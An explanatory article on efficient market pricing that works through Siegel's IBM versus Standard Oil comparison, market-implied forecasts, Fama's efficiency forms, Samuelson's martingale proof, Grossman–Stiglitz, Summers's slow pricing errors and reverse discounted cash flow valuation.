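# Efficient market pricing and why correct forecasts about companies do not become investment returns

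## What a share price already contains

Efficient market pricing is the idea that a share's price already reflects what people know about the company, so trading on that knowledge earns nothing extra. A share is part ownership of a company and entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out. Most of those payments lie in the future, so when buyers and sellers agree on a price, they are also roughly agreeing on a forecast. Someone can therefore predict a company's success quite accurately and still do no better than anyone else by buying its shares, if other traders also predicted it and paid a higher price as a result. Economists have tested the idea on market data since the 1950s, with mixed results.

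### IBM and Standard Oil, 1950 to 2003

Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, illustrates the point in *The Future for Investors* (2005). He asks readers to imagine going back to 1950, knowing how the next half century turned out, and choosing between shares of IBM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became ExxonMobil. They must reinvest every dividend (the cash a company pays its shareholders) in the same company and may not sell until 2003. The growth rates and returns below come from Siegel's book, and the valuations come from a Knowledge at Wharton article about it.

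| 1950–2003 | IBM | Standard Oil of New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue per share, yearly | 12.19% | 8.04% |
| Growth in earnings (profit) per share, yearly | 10.94% | 7.47% |
| Growth in dividends per share, yearly | 9.19% | 7.11% |
| Average price as a multiple of yearly earnings | 26.76 | 12.97 |
| Average dividend yield (dividend ÷ price) | 2.18% | 5.19% |
| Total return, yearly | 13.83% | 14.42% |
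| Final value of $1,000 | about $960,000 | about $1,260,000 |

The industries diverged even more than the companies did. Technology rose from 3% of the value of the American stock market to almost 18%, while oil fell from about 20% to less than 5%. Someone who knew all of this in 1950 but knew nothing about share prices would have bought IBM and ended up with about $300,000 less.

Without dividends, IBM's return was about 11.4% a year and Standard Oil's was 8.8%, so over 53 years IBM's share price rose 306-fold and Standard Oil's rose 86-fold. But Standard Oil shareholders received more than twice as much in dividends per dollar invested, and reinvested them in shares that cost half as much relative to profits. *How to Become a Retirement Millionaire* (Dyson, 2007) quotes Siegel's calculation that reinvestment left the Standard Oil investor with almost 15 times the original number of shares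 and the IBM investor with three times. The Standard Oil investor ended up with more money because the additional shares more than made up for the smaller rise in price.

Standard Oil's share price grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than its earnings, while IBM's grew only about 0.4 points faster. If the price and earnings growth rates cover the same years, investors in 2003 paid nearly twice as much for a dollar of Standard Oil's profit as investors in 1950 did. One can't simply subtract the effect of this increase from the return, because reinvested dividends would have bought more shares if the price had stayed low. Still, the increase suggests that buyers in 1950 were more pessimistic about oil than later buyers were.

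Standard Oil's lead over IBM doesn't depend on ending the comparison in 2003. A later edition of another Siegel book, *Stocks for the Long Run*, extends it to 2010, by which point $10,000 had become about $15 million in IBM and $33 million in Standard Oil, according to Denewiler's *How Compounding Can Turn Underperfomers Into Big Winners*. Total Real Returns' *IBM,XOM,DD* puts IBM at 7.80% a year and ExxonMobil at 9.68% from June 1972 to April 2026. But these are only two companies, Siegel picked them with hindsight, and he has a commercial interest in the lesson. He joined WisdomTree, a firm that built an index weighted by dividends, as a senior adviser, according to Wharton Magazine's *The Next Long Run*. Although one investor can reinvest every dividend, all investors together cannot, because somebody has to sell the extra shares. For that reason, CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Stocks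 for the Long Run Revisited* (2026) treats historical returns of this kind as overstated.

Siegel calls the lesson the "growth trap", which seems too strong for IBM. By his figures, $1,000 spread over the whole market in 1950 grew to about $280,000, so IBM's shareholders did more than three times as well as the average investor. IBM's price in 1950 contained much of its future growth, but evidently not all of it, and Standard Oil's price contained even less of what followed.

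### The forecast inside the price

Knowledge at Wharton quotes Siegel as saying that the return on a stock depends "solely on whether this earnings growth exceeds what investors expected". That is nearly right, but explaining what it leaves out requires a few definitions.

A company's *fundamentals* are its business results, such as sales, profits, cash flow and growth, not its share price. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders nothing for ten years, then pay $259 per share and close. Investors will pay less than $259 for a share today, because money is worth less when it arrives later, and less again when it is uncertain. If they demand a return of 10% a year for this kind of risk, they will pay $100, which grows to $259 in ten years at that rate. The $100 is the *present value* of the payment, and the 10% is the *required return*, or discount rate. Siegel's sentence leaves out this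 return, which the holder earns even if nothing surprises anyone.

The same calculation works in reverse. If the price is $100 and investors require a 10% return, they must on balance expect $259 in ten years. That figure is the *market-implied forecast*, the future results that would justify today's price. The forecast takes more effort to work out for real companies, which make many payments, but the principle is the same. *Expectations Investing* (Rappaport and Mauboussin, 2001) recommends this approach to investors: start with the price and solve for the expectations.

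Suppose an analyst correctly predicts the $259 payment and buys the share at $100. She earns 10% a year, like every other holder. Now suppose the payment turns out to be $300. An analyst who predicted $285 and bought at $100 earns about 11.6% a year. Her forecast was wrong, but closer than the $259 implied by the price. The 1.6 points she earned above the required return are her *excess return*, or alpha. To earn it, she has to buy before other investors raise their forecasts. If within a year they also expect $300, the price jumps to about $127, and anyone who buys after that earns 10% a year, however good their forecast.

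A correct forecast about a company therefore earns an excess return only if it is more accurate than the forecast already reflected in the share price. Racetrack bettors similarly have to compare a horse's chances with its odds. A horse that wins half the time is a bad bet if a winning $1 ticket pays back $1.80, while a horse that wins one race in five is a good bet if the ticket pays back $6.

Instead of working backwards from the price, researchers and traders often use the *consensus forecast*, the average or median of analysts' published forecasts, as a stand-in for what the market expects. This is convenient but can mislead, because published forecasts mostly cover profits over the next few quarters or years, whereas the price also depends on all the years after that. Rappaport and Mauboussin call short-term earnings "a poor proxy" for the way the market values stocks. An analyst may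 therefore forecast next year's profit more accurately than the consensus without knowing anything that the price doesn't already reflect.

### Which information?

Whether a forecast can earn an excess return depends on the information used to make it. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information. He then sorted the evidence by the type of information, and his distinctions are now standard.

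- **Weak form:** prices reflect the history of past prices. If so, nobody can profit by studying charts.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices reflect everything obviously public, such as annual reports, earnings announcements and news of stock splits. If so, reading the accounts carefully does not help either.
- **Strong form:** prices reflect all information, including what only a few people hold. If so, even a company's own officers could not profit from what they know.

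The semi-strong form of market efficiency concerns forecasts made from public facts. An analyst who predicts IBM's profits from its filings, industry statistics and newspapers is using facts that everyone else has. If the market is efficient in this sense, trading on her forecast earns no extra return on average, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

Investors constantly disagree about what public facts mean, and Fama did not regard disagreement by itself as evidence against efficiency. It becomes evidence only if some investors can "consistently make better evaluations of available information than are implicit in market prices". The theory does not rule out such investors, so whether they exist, and how many there are, is a question for data.

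In 1970 Fama read the data as showing that prices passed the weak and semi-strong tests, with limited evidence against the strong form. He has since grown impatient with these labels. In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he told Joseph Walker that they described the tests economists were running, not the nature of the market, and that the better question is "who is it efficient for?" He thinks the market is efficient for the general public but not for an insider with news that will move the price. He guesses that a very small fraction of professional investors show signs of knowing something the price doesn't already contain.

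### Why a test of efficiency is also a test of something else

An excess return is a return above the required return, which nobody can observe. In the invented example, a payment of $259 on a $100 share gave no excess return, but only because investors had required 10% a year. If they had required 8%, the same price would have implied a forecast of about $216, and the $259 payment would have beaten it, giving an excess return of two percentage points a year. An economist who sees only the price and the payment cannot tell these cases apart without a theory of how much return investors require for a given risk.

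Every test of market efficiency also tests the economist's model of risk, so when a test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama called this the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

Siegel found, for example, that the shares in the S&P 500 index (500 large American companies) with the lowest prices relative to earnings returned almost 3% a year more than the index, and those with the highest returned 2% a year less, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An economist could test this gap against the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a share's required return depends only on its beta, which is how strongly the share tends to move with the market as a whole. If differences in beta do not account for the gap, the economist has rejected the joint claim that the market is efficient and the model is correct. As Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*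 explains, that does not reveal which part of the claim is false. Investors may overpay for growth, or cheap companies may carry a risk that beta misses, in which case investors sensibly demand a higher return for holding them.

Fama finds the risk explanation at least plausible, because cheap shares tend to belong to companies that are doing badly. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a 1994 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, which found that returns on cheap shares had been no more variable than returns on expensive ones. This is evidence against the risk explanation but doesn't rule it out, because investors might fear things other than variability.

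This could become an excuse for never giving up on efficiency, and the Australian economists object to that use of it. They write that a predictable return can always be attributed to some unmeasured risk, but that the explanation is then "empirically empty". Fama does not explain every predictable return this way. Shares that have risen recently tend to keep rising for a short while, a pattern economists call momentum, and he does not believe that it tracks risk because the set of shares involved changes too quickly. He told Walker that momentum is an embarrassment to the theory, although he doubts that professional managers can make money from it.

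### Hard to beat is not the same as right

Prices may have a real flaw that nobody can use, so "prices are hard to beat" and "prices are right" are different claims, though a lot of writing on the subject confuses them. The first means that investors cannot reliably earn excess returns. The second means that each price is close to the present value of what the company will deliver, as far as anyone could judge from the information available. Walker put both claims to Fama, using the economist Richard Thaler's phrases "no free lunch" and "the price is right". Fama objected that "right" has no meaning until somebody specifies a model, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

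Correct prices are hard to beat, but the Australian economists explain why wrong prices can be too. If prices drifted far from fundamentals and returned only slowly, they would still respond to news within minutes, their monthly movements would still look random, and professional managers would still struggle to outperform. All the usual evidence for efficiency would be present even though prices were wrong most of the time.

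Even a large pricing error can be hard to detect from a share's returns. Suppose a share costs 30% more than it is worth and the gap will close evenly over ten years. The error lowers its holders' return by about 2.6 percentage points a year. If the return also swings by 20 points or so in a typical year, a statistician would need more than two centuries of data to distinguish the error's effect from chance, far longer than the ten years the gap lasts. An investor who could identify many such shares at once would need far less time, but she would first have to know what each of them was worth.

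Even investors who know that a price is wrong sometimes cannot profit from it. In the late 1990s the share prices of many internet companies rose far higher than their later profits justified. A sceptic could have sold the shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. In an article for Econlib, the finance scholars Steven Jones and Jeffry Netter point out that most of these shares were hard to borrow, and that a short seller who did borrow them risked enthusiastic buyers pushing the price even higher. The sceptic could be right about both the company and its price and still lose money by acting too soon.

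## Theory: why a correct forecast can earn nothing extra

Suppose a share will make a single payment of either $120 or $80 a year from now. Investors as a whole give $120 a 60% chance, so they expect $104 on average (0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80). If they require a 4% return for this kind of risk, they will pay $100 today. Whether an analyst should buy at that price depends on how her own estimate compares with 60%.

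| Analyst's estimate of the chance of $120 | Expected payment | Expected return at $100 | Expected excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $102 | 2% | −2 points |
| 60% | $104 | 4% | 0 |
| 70% | $108 | 8% | +4 points |

Suppose a share costs $100, will pay either $120 or $80, and is priced to give the 4% expected return that investors require for its risk. That price implies a 60% chance of $120. An analyst who also forecasts 60% has no reason to trade on her forecast, even if it is exactly right. If she forecasts 70% and is right, she can buy the share and earn 4 points more than the required return, on average. If she forecasts 55%, she expects a return of only 2%, which is too little for the risk, so she avoids the share or sells it short. That is a mistake if the true chance is 60%, even though she named the likelier outcome and will look right if the share pays $120. She gives up a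 fair 4% return if she avoids the share and can expect to lose money if she sells it short.

A high success rate doesn't help either. If everybody agrees that $120 is 95% likely, the price is about $113.50. An analyst who predicts $120 for shares like this one will be right 19 times out of 20. But she earns less than 6% when she is right and loses almost 30% when she is wrong, so her average return is the required 4%.

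She can make money even if her forecast is less accurate than the one in the price. Suppose the true chance is 70%, investors say 60% and she says 90%. Her estimate is twice as far off as theirs, but she still buys and earns the same 4 points on each share, though she will probably buy too many. Her profit depends on whether, over many trades, the true value tends to lie on the same side of the price as her estimate.

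Even if she is right about the 70%, she loses a fifth of her money three times in ten, so she would need about 80 separate bets like this before her average excess return stood out clearly from luck.

### Samuelson's proof

Suppose a report on the same company is due in six months, and investors think it equally likely to raise their estimate to 75% or lower it to 45%. The price will then be about $107.90 or about $96.10. These average $102, which is today's $100 plus half a year's required return. The two estimates have to average today's 60%, because if investors expected the report to leave their estimate at 65% on average, they would already have reason to believe 65%, and the price would be higher today. Investors can know that the report will move the price, and even by how much, but not in which direction.

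Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, proved a general version of this in his 1965 paper *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He had probably worked it out by the end of the 1950s. Delcey suggests in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that Samuelson hesitated to publish because the result was so simple.

Samuelson wrote about futures contracts, in which two people agree today on a price for delivering a commodity, such as wheat, at a later date. On the delivery date the price of a contract has to equal the price of wheat itself, because otherwise traders could buy in one market, sell in the other and pocket the difference. Before that date nobody knows what wheat will cost. Samuelson assumed that traders do know how likely each possible price is, and that competition drives the contract to the average of the possibilities. Let P be the price of wheat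 on delivery, Iₜ what traders know on day t, and Yₜ the price of the contract that day. Writing E(P | Iₜ) for the average of P given what they know, the assumption is:

Yₜ = E(P | Iₜ)

A day later traders know a little more, and the price becomes Yₜ₊₁ = E(P | Iₜ₊₁). The last step uses a rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations: the best estimate that anyone can make today of tomorrow's best estimate is today's estimate. Therefore:

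E(Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ) = Yₜ

The expected price tomorrow equals today's price, which makes the sequence of prices a *martingale*. Samuelson then replaced the expected gain of zero with a constant percentage gain per period, which allows for the return investors require.

In 1973 he extended the result to shares. Stephen LeRoy, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives the algebra in *Capital Market Efficiency* (1990). If investors always expect to earn the required return, today's price is the sum of the dividend and price they expect next year, divided by one plus that return. Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after. Substituting each price into the one before leaves only dividends, so today's price is the present value of all expected dividends. The steps also work in reverse, so if a share's price equals the present value of its expected dividends, nobody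 can forecast returns beyond the required return.

Dividends can therefore be easy to predict even when returns are not. Suppose a company will pay $4 next year, and everyone correctly expects it to pay $8 every year after that. At a required return of 4%, the share costs about $196 today. In a year it will cost $200, and the holder will also have received $4, for a total return of 4%. The dividend then doubles as forecast, and anyone who buys at $200 earns 4% again. The doubling brings extra profit only to people who held the share when investors still expected $4 a year forever and the price was $100.

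Wall Street analysts value companies by discounting their future cash flows, while economists say that returns are unpredictable. LeRoy thinks their long feud is largely a misunderstanding, since the two views are mathematically the same. Their actual disagreement is about whether prices equal the discounted value or move around it. Investors can profit by buying shares that look cheap only in the second case.

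Samuelson's proof assumes that prices are "properly anticipated", meaning that traders already know the right probabilities. He did not claim to have shown that real traders do, and he wrote that the result "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well". He also did not rule out an analyst who knows that an event has a 70% chance when everyone else says 60%, because the price is unpredictable only to someone who knows no more than the market does. According to Delcey, Samuelson concluded in 1973 that somebody could succeed by analysing fundamentals even though price changes were random.

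The version for shares also assumes that the price does not grow faster than the required return forever and that the required return is constant, as it would be if investors did not mind risk. Without the first assumption, there could be a speculative bubble, in which investors knowingly pay more than the present value of the dividends because they expect someone else to pay even more. Sims's *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* shows that when investors do mind risk, prices should still behave like a martingale over short periods, but economists should not build this property into long-term projections.

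Samuelson's result is that prices follow a martingale, which requires only that the average change be zero. People often describe it as saying that prices follow a random walk, which is a stronger claim because each change must be independent of the earlier ones. In a martingale, traders may know that next week will be turbulent without knowing which way prices will go. In *Samuelson Interview* (2018), Samuelson told the finance scholar Robert Merton that he had "never believed in the true random walk". He said that if prices really followed one, a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

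### News about profits and news about returns

A constant required return is the least plausible of these assumptions, and the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller found a way to do without it. In *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors* (1986), they linked the price of shares, relative to dividends, to expected dividend growth and expected discount rates. The link follows from the definition of a return, which is next year's price plus the dividend, divided by today's price. If a share is expensive relative to its dividends, then either the dividends will grow quickly or future returns will be low, unless there is a bubble. Campbell (1991), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, applied the same reasoning to changes:

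unexpected return ≈ change in expected dividend growth − change in expected future returns

Both terms sum over all future periods, giving distant ones slightly less weight, and the formula is approximate because it uses logarithms. The second term has a minus sign because a share that pays the same dividends can offer a higher return only if its price falls. A profit that investors correctly expected appears in neither term, so it adds nothing to the return on the day the company reports it.

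An analyst can therefore be right about a company's profits, know something nobody else does, and still lose money. Suppose a company pays $4 a year forever and investors require a 4% return, so the price is $100. The analyst alone predicts, correctly, that it will pay $4.40 from this year on. If nothing else changes, the price rises to $110 when other investors find out, and with the dividend she earns 14.4%. But if the required return rises from 4% to 5% in the same year, the price falls to $88, and even with the dividend she loses 7.6%.

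How much this matters depends on whether the required return rose for all shares or only for the analyst's. If it rose for all shares, a similar share that kept paying $4 has lost 16%, so she did much better. She could have earned the difference by selling the similar share short when she bought hers. If the required return rose only for her company, perhaps because its business became riskier, the short sale would not have protected her. The company's own accounts may have caused the rise, since *A Matter of Principle* argues that accounting reports contain news about discount rates as well as cash flows.

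In a 1990 working paper, Campbell estimated the size of the two terms using monthly returns on the American market from 1927 to 1988. He attributed a third of the variance of unexpected returns to changes in expected dividends, a third to changes in expected returns, and a third to the two moving together. When the expected return rose by 1%, prices fell by 4% or 5%, because such rises tend to last. In *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (1991), Campbell and Ammer found that news about future returns drove most of the movement in the market's excess returns in postwar data.

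These estimates depend on which variables the economist uses to forecast returns. They also describe the market as a whole, where good news about one company partly cancels bad news about another, so news about profits should matter more for a single company. Still, the estimates suggest that even an excellent forecast of total corporate profits would miss a large part of what moves the market.

Economists disagree about how to interpret the second term, the expected return. In the formula, it is whatever holders will earn on average, whether or not they demanded it. A share can have a low expected return in this sense because investors have foolishly bid it up or because they consider it unusually safe. The data show that something other than dividends moves prices, but not whether those movements are sensible.

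There is fairly strong evidence that something other than dividend forecasts moves share prices. Around 1980, LeRoy and Richard Porter, and separately Shiller, reported that prices moved more than they would if investors simply forecast dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. Defenders of efficiency found statistical biases in these early tests, but according to LeRoy, later tests without those biases still showed too much movement, though perhaps by less. In *Stock Prices, Earnings and Expected Dividends*, Campbell and Shiller (1988) estimated that yearly returns were two to four times as variable as that simple theory implies. LeRoy's most striking example is October 19, 1987, when American shares lost about 22% in a day although no unusual economic news came out.

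Shiller attributed the price movements to investor sentiment. Campbell's *Empirical Financial Economics* gives the efficient-market reply that the risk of holding shares, or investors' willingness to bear it, may change over time, and either would change the return they require. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, and the size of the movements cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why research has to pay something

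Traders in Samuelson's model get their information for free, but real analysts need salaries, data and time. This leads to a paradox. If prices already reflect everything that research could reveal, nobody gains by doing research, but if nobody does any, prices cannot reflect what it would have revealed. LeRoy begins his article with an old joke in which one economist tells another not to bother with a $100 bill on the pavement because somebody would have picked it up if it were real, which is sound advice only if some people do check.

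Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modeled the paradox in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, in which traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Traders can pay a fee to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, but nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price. Traders who don't pay know this, so they treat a high price as a sign of good news.

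Traders who did not pay for information cannot infer it perfectly from the price, because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random. In real markets, for example, shareholders might sell to pay for a house. When the price rises, the traders who did not pay cannot tell whether somebody has learned something or fewer shares are for sale. Economists call movements unrelated to information *noise*.

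Traders who pay for information profit from those who don't, buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. As more traders pay, the price reflects more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep switching between buying information and going without until the informed, after paying the fee, are no better off than the uninformed. The price then reflects only some of the information, a state Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

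Their model also gives the size of the gap. As long as some traders pay and others don't:

share of the information missing from the price = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the fee, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n measures the quality of the research. If research can explain half of the variation in the asset's return, n equals 1. In an example where n is 1, each trader has $1 million and a relative risk aversion of 2, a common value in economic models. If the research costs $25,000, about a tenth of what it reveals stays out of the price. If it costs $5,000, only about 2% does.

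The formula does not include the amount of noise. With a given number of informed traders, more noise makes prices less informative. But it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly.

Without noise, no number of informed traders is stable in the model. If any traders pay for research, the price reveals everything they know, so each could do as well without paying the fee. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing and research is worth buying. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot fully reflect costly information. They also expect little trading when prices reveal almost everything, because traders then have nearly the same beliefs.

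The analyst who correctly says 70% can therefore exist in an equilibrium, and her excess return may be no more than the cost of her work. If she puts $1 million into the share, her 4 points are worth $40,000 on average. After paying $40,000 for the research, she is left with the required return, and with only $100,000 to invest she would have lost by doing the research at all. (She might invest more, but past some size her own buying would push the price up.)

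The economist Michael Jensen had already proposed a weaker definition of efficiency that allows for this. As *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* describes it, prices reflect information up to the point where the expected profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost of collecting it. Most defenders of efficient markets can accept this definition, and Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine the idea of efficient markets, "not destroy it". But the weaker definition is harder to test, because researchers have to measure the cost of collecting information before deciding that an excess return is too high.

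### Errors too slow to see

In the Grossman and Stiglitz model, the errors in prices are about as large as the cost of correcting them. Lawrence Summers argued in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (1986) that much larger errors could survive. He modeled the market price as the true value multiplied by an error, which fades slowly while new errors keep arriving. He assumed that the typical error is close to 30% and shrinks by 2% of its remaining size each month, so half of it is gone after about three years.

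Prices in a market like that would be badly wrong much of the time, and Summers asked whether the usual tests would detect it. If prices overshoot and then return to value, high returns should tend to come before low ones. But in his example the correlation between one month's return and the next is only −0.008. With 50 years of monthly data, the margin of error on that correlation is about five times as large. An economist would need just over 5,000 years of data for an even chance of detecting the pattern.

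Other tests do little better, and a quick reaction to news doesn't show that the price is right. Summers also considered an economist who somehow knows the true value every month. When the market is 28% too cheap, its expected excess return over the next month is about 0.56%, while monthly returns typically vary by 6%. Even with 50 years of data, this economist would have only about an even chance of rejecting the hypothesis that the market is efficient.

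This is compatible with LeRoy's algebra, which equates unpredictable returns with correct prices, because the algebra is about returns that are exactly unpredictable. Returns that are very slightly predictable for a long time are compatible with large pricing errors, because half a percent a month adds up over several years. Campbell's estimate that prices fall by 4% or 5% when the expected return rises by 1% relies on the same arithmetic. Jacques-Olivier Charron argues in *Inefficient Debate* (2017) that economists who infer correct prices from unpredictable ones rely on a hypothesis that nobody tests.

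Summers thought speculators would have as much trouble as economists detecting pricing errors. If the errors leave no visible trace in past returns, it is hard to see how anyone would learn to exploit them. Speculators who did notice them would expect small, uncertain gains, so they would trade cautiously and reduce the errors only a little.

His statistics show only that large errors could exist. For evidence that they do, he relied on a few cases in which the value can be observed directly. Closed-end funds, which own a portfolio of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange, often sell for less than their portfolios are worth. Certain British government bonds were a worse deal than a combination of other bonds, whatever tax an investor paid. Yet when the economist Steven Schaefer compared the period-by-period returns of one of these bonds with those of the better combination, the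 difference was not statistically significant, so an economist who looked only at returns would have missed a mispricing that was certain.

The simplest reply to Summers is that he agrees it is supremely difficult to earn abnormal returns from public information. He also says that his argument does not change the advice that efficient-market theorists give to investors. *Testing the Random Walk Theory*, a set of lecture slides, defends the tests along these lines. Many people believe that a moderately clever person can get rich because shares are so often mispriced, but according to the slides, the research shows that returns are much less predictable than that belief requires. This is a fair defence of the claim that markets are hard to beat, but not of the claim that prices are right.

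Another reply is that slow pricing errors and slow changes in the required return look the same in the data. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* proposes separating them by looking at returns over very short periods. The required return should hardly change from one week to the next, so if weekly returns are predictable, fads are the likelier cause. But this test works best for errors that disappear quickly, and Summers was worried about errors that last.

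Economists also looked for the slow reversals directly, in returns over three to five years. In 1988, two teams reported that low returns over such periods tended to precede high ones. One team, which included Summers and James Poterba, could not rule out chance even with 60 years of data. The Australian economists who surveyed the evidence in 2000 called it fragile, which is roughly what one would expect from Summers's own calculation.

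### Knowing the price is wrong and being unable to fix it

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, two of the economists behind the 1994 study of cheap and expensive shares, raised a different objection in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Textbooks describe arbitrage as a trade that needs no money and carries no risk, so many small traders will correct a wrong price. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that a few specialists actually do most arbitrage, using other people's money. Clients often can't evaluate the trades, so they judge the specialists by their results.

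Suppose that a fund manager has $10 million from clients, correctly judges that a share priced at $80 is worth $100, and puts all the money into it. The price then falls to $60 before it recovers, so the fund is worth $7.5 million. The gain still to come has risen from 25% to 67%, but her clients see that she has lost a quarter of their money. If they withdraw $3 million, she has to sell shares at $60, which may push the price down further. When the price reaches $100, the clients have $10.5 million, including the $3 million they withdrew, instead of $12.5 million. If she had also borrowed $10 million to buy more shares, a fall to $40 would have left the fund with nothing.

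The money available to correct a price may therefore shrink when the error is largest. A manager who foresees this will hold some money back, which makes the error larger from the start. Limits on borrowing and short selling have a similar effect. Short-selling limits kept sceptics out of internet shares in the late 1990s. Miller (1979) noted in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* that the standard argument for random prices relies on speculators selling short before every expected fall.

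Samuelson had made a related point when he reviewed a book that promised easy profits. He told Merton that the theme of the review was that "there is no such thing as a perfect hedge", and joked that it might have some bearing on Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund Merton had helped to found. Banks had to rescue the fund in 1998 after it bet that price gaps would close and they widened instead.

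The clearest evidence for limits to arbitrage comes from assets that make identical payments. They should have the same price whatever investors think about risk, so the joint-hypothesis problem does not arise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) cites a 1999 study by Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora, which found that shares in the oil group Royal Dutch Shell had different prices in the United States and the Netherlands. Summers gives the example of stock market futures, which track the market perfectly if held to the end, but which traders had often priced to return several percentage points more than the shares.

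Defenders of efficiency can reply that Shleifer and Vishny's argument leaves out investors who can wait for a price to recover, such as those who trade with their own money and funds that forbid clients to withdraw for years. If a gap between price and value persists anyway, the market may still be efficient by Jensen's definition, because the gap may be smaller than the cost and risk of closing it. This explanation is reasonable for small gaps, but for large ones it risks becoming as empty as attributing every predictable return to an unmeasured risk, unless somebody can show what the cost was.

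## Inference from prices: working out what the market expects

The forecast implied by a price is easy to work out when a share makes a single payment. For companies that pay out cash every year, investors use a *reverse discounted cash flow*, which starts with the price and solves for the whole series of payments.

### Growth that never changes

The simplest valuation assumes that the cash paid to shareholders will grow at the same rate forever. The present values of all the payments then add up to a short formula:

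price = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth)

Suppose a share costs $100 and will pay a $2 dividend next year. The dividend is 2% of the price, so the required return must exceed dividend growth by two percentage points. If investors require 8%, they expect dividends to grow 6% a year forever.

Suppose the dividend does grow 6% a year. After a year the holder has received $2, and the next payment will be $2.12. Investors still require 8%, so the share now costs $2.12 ÷ 0.02, or $106. She has earned $2 in cash and $6 from the rise in price, which is a return of 8%. She earns 8% every year after that too, so an analyst who predicted the 6% growth perfectly earns no excess return.

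If growth is going to be 6.5% and other investors discover this soon after she buys, the price jumps to about $133. An extra half a percentage point of growth raises the price by a third because the formula divides by the small difference between the required return and the growth rate. Kay (2000), in *Stretching the figures*, applied this to a forecast by James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, who thought the Dow Jones index of large American companies was worth 36,000. They assumed growth of 5% and a required return of 5.5%. With growth of 5.25% the index would be worth 72,000, with growth of 5.5% its value would be infinite, and with the original growth rate but a required return of 6% it would be worth 18,000.

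### Ten fast years, then 3%

A company that outgrew the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy, so analysts usually assume that fast growth ends. Take the same share, with a price of $100 and a first payment of $2 a year from now. Payments grow at an unknown fast rate g until year ten and at 3% a year afterwards. With r as the required return:

price = Σ (t = 1 to 10) 2(1 + g)^(t−1) ÷ (1 + r)^t + [2(1 + g)^9 × 1.03 ÷ (r − 0.03)] ÷ (1 + r)^10

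The sum gives the present value of the first ten payments. The part in square brackets uses the constant-growth formula to value all later payments as of year ten, and the last division discounts that value to today. There is no simple formula for g, but a spreadsheet can find it instantly by trying different values until the total is $100.

| | Required return 8% | Required return 7% |
|---|---|---|
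| Implied fast growth, yearly | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| Payment in year 10 | $7.72 | $5.82 |
| Present value of the first ten payments | $26.3 | $23.8 |
| Value in year 10 of all later payments | $159.1 | $149.9 |
| Present value of all later payments | $73.7 | $76.2 |
| Price | $100 | $100 |

About three quarters of the price pays for cash that arrives after year ten.

### One price, two unknowns

Both columns of the table fit the same share at the same price. Lowering the required return by one point lowers the implied growth by 3.6 points and the payment in year ten by a quarter. Economists call this an *identification problem* because one equation has two unknowns, so the price alone cannot separate high expected growth from a low required return. If growth is constant, a $2 payment on a $100 share fixes only the difference between the required return and the growth rate. Required returns of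 7%, 8% and 10% fit growth of 5%, 6% and 8%, respectively, equally well.

Suppose an analyst correctly forecasts fast growth of 14% for this share. If she buys at $100 and holds it, she earns about 7.4% a year. That is a small excess return if investors required 7%. If they required 8%, they were expecting more growth than she was, and she should not have bought. She can't tell from the price whether she is more or less optimistic than the market.

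The range of answers gets wider for expensive shares. In *Of Mines, Forests, and Impatience*, Bernstein applied a model from Cliff Asness of the investment firm AQR to a share priced at 100 times its yearly profit. In the model, profits grow quickly for five years while the company pays no dividends. The company then pays out half its profits, and growth slows to 6% over the next five years. The price implies initial profit growth of 28% a year if investors expect to earn 8%, 42% if they expect 10%, 63% if they expect 15% and 78% if they expect 20%.

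The 100 largest shares on the Nasdaq exchange sold at about that multiple when Bernstein wrote, around the end of the technology boom. AQR's *Bubble Logic* (2000) lists three possible explanations for prices that high. Investors might knowingly have accepted very low returns, they might have expected exceptional growth for an exceptionally long time, or they might not have thought about either. The paper calls the first two highly unlikely and concludes that there was a bubble. That may well be right, but ruling out any of the explanations takes evidence other than the price. Bernstein uses a 1993 study, which found that profits for the most expensive fifth of shares grew only about 20% more than the market's over six years, and no faster than the market's after that.

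A third unknown is how sure investors are about growth. Suppose that for the earlier $100 share, with constant growth and a required return of 8%, investors think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6.8%. The share is worth about $33 in the first case and $167 in the second, which averages $100. Average expected growth is 4.4%, lower than the 6% the formula gives for a single growth rate, because fast growth adds more to the value than slow growth takes away.

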